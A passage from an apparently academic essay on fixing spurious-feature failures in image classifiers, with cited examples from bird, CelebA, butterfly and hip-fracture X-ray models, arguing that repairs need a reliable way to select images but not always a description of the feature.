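Developers can arguably act only on failures they can describe. Kim and colleagues point out that methods based on sample images leave people to work out what the images share, while a keyword names the group. A developer can use that name to label training images for retraining, collect more examples or warn users.

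However, some repairs need only example images. Wang and colleagues retrained just the final layer of existing classifiers on images in which the spurious features were weak. They report that this greatly reduced the accuracy gap between images with and without those features, with little loss of overall accuracy. People had to judge which features were spurious, but the retraining used no descriptions.

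Chen and colleagues repaired a bird classifier without retraining it. They compared the features active on water backgrounds with those active on land and switched off the ones the two groups did not share. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for a method that removes concepts by name, such as "bamboo" and "forest". Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The features did not have to be named, but sorting the images required knowing that the background mattered.

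The manifold-compactness study comes closest to repairing a failure without knowing what it is. CelebA had no label for vintage portraits, so the researchers added the images from that group directly to the training data. They also added photographs of blond men, using existing labels. Accuracy on the worst labelled group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, compared with 42.4% when they added the same number of random images. The experiment doesn't show how much the vintage portraits contributed, because vintage style was not a labelled group and the photographs of blond men could account for most of the gain.

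These results show that a repair requires a reliable way to pick out the relevant images, but not necessarily a description. Understanding the attribute matters more when deciding whether to make a repair. Wang and colleagues found one feature that responds to flowers, which is a shortcut for "monarch butterfly" but part of the object for "daisy". Suppressing it for every class would make the model worse at recognizing daisies, and a developer can tell the two cases apart only by knowing what the feature responds to.

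A developer can check whether the hip-fracture model relies on the scanner without being able to see what the scanner leaves in the image. If the files record the scanner type, the developer can compare accuracy across scanners and balance the training data. If they don't, the developer could collect X-rays of the same patients on different machines and check whether the predictions change.
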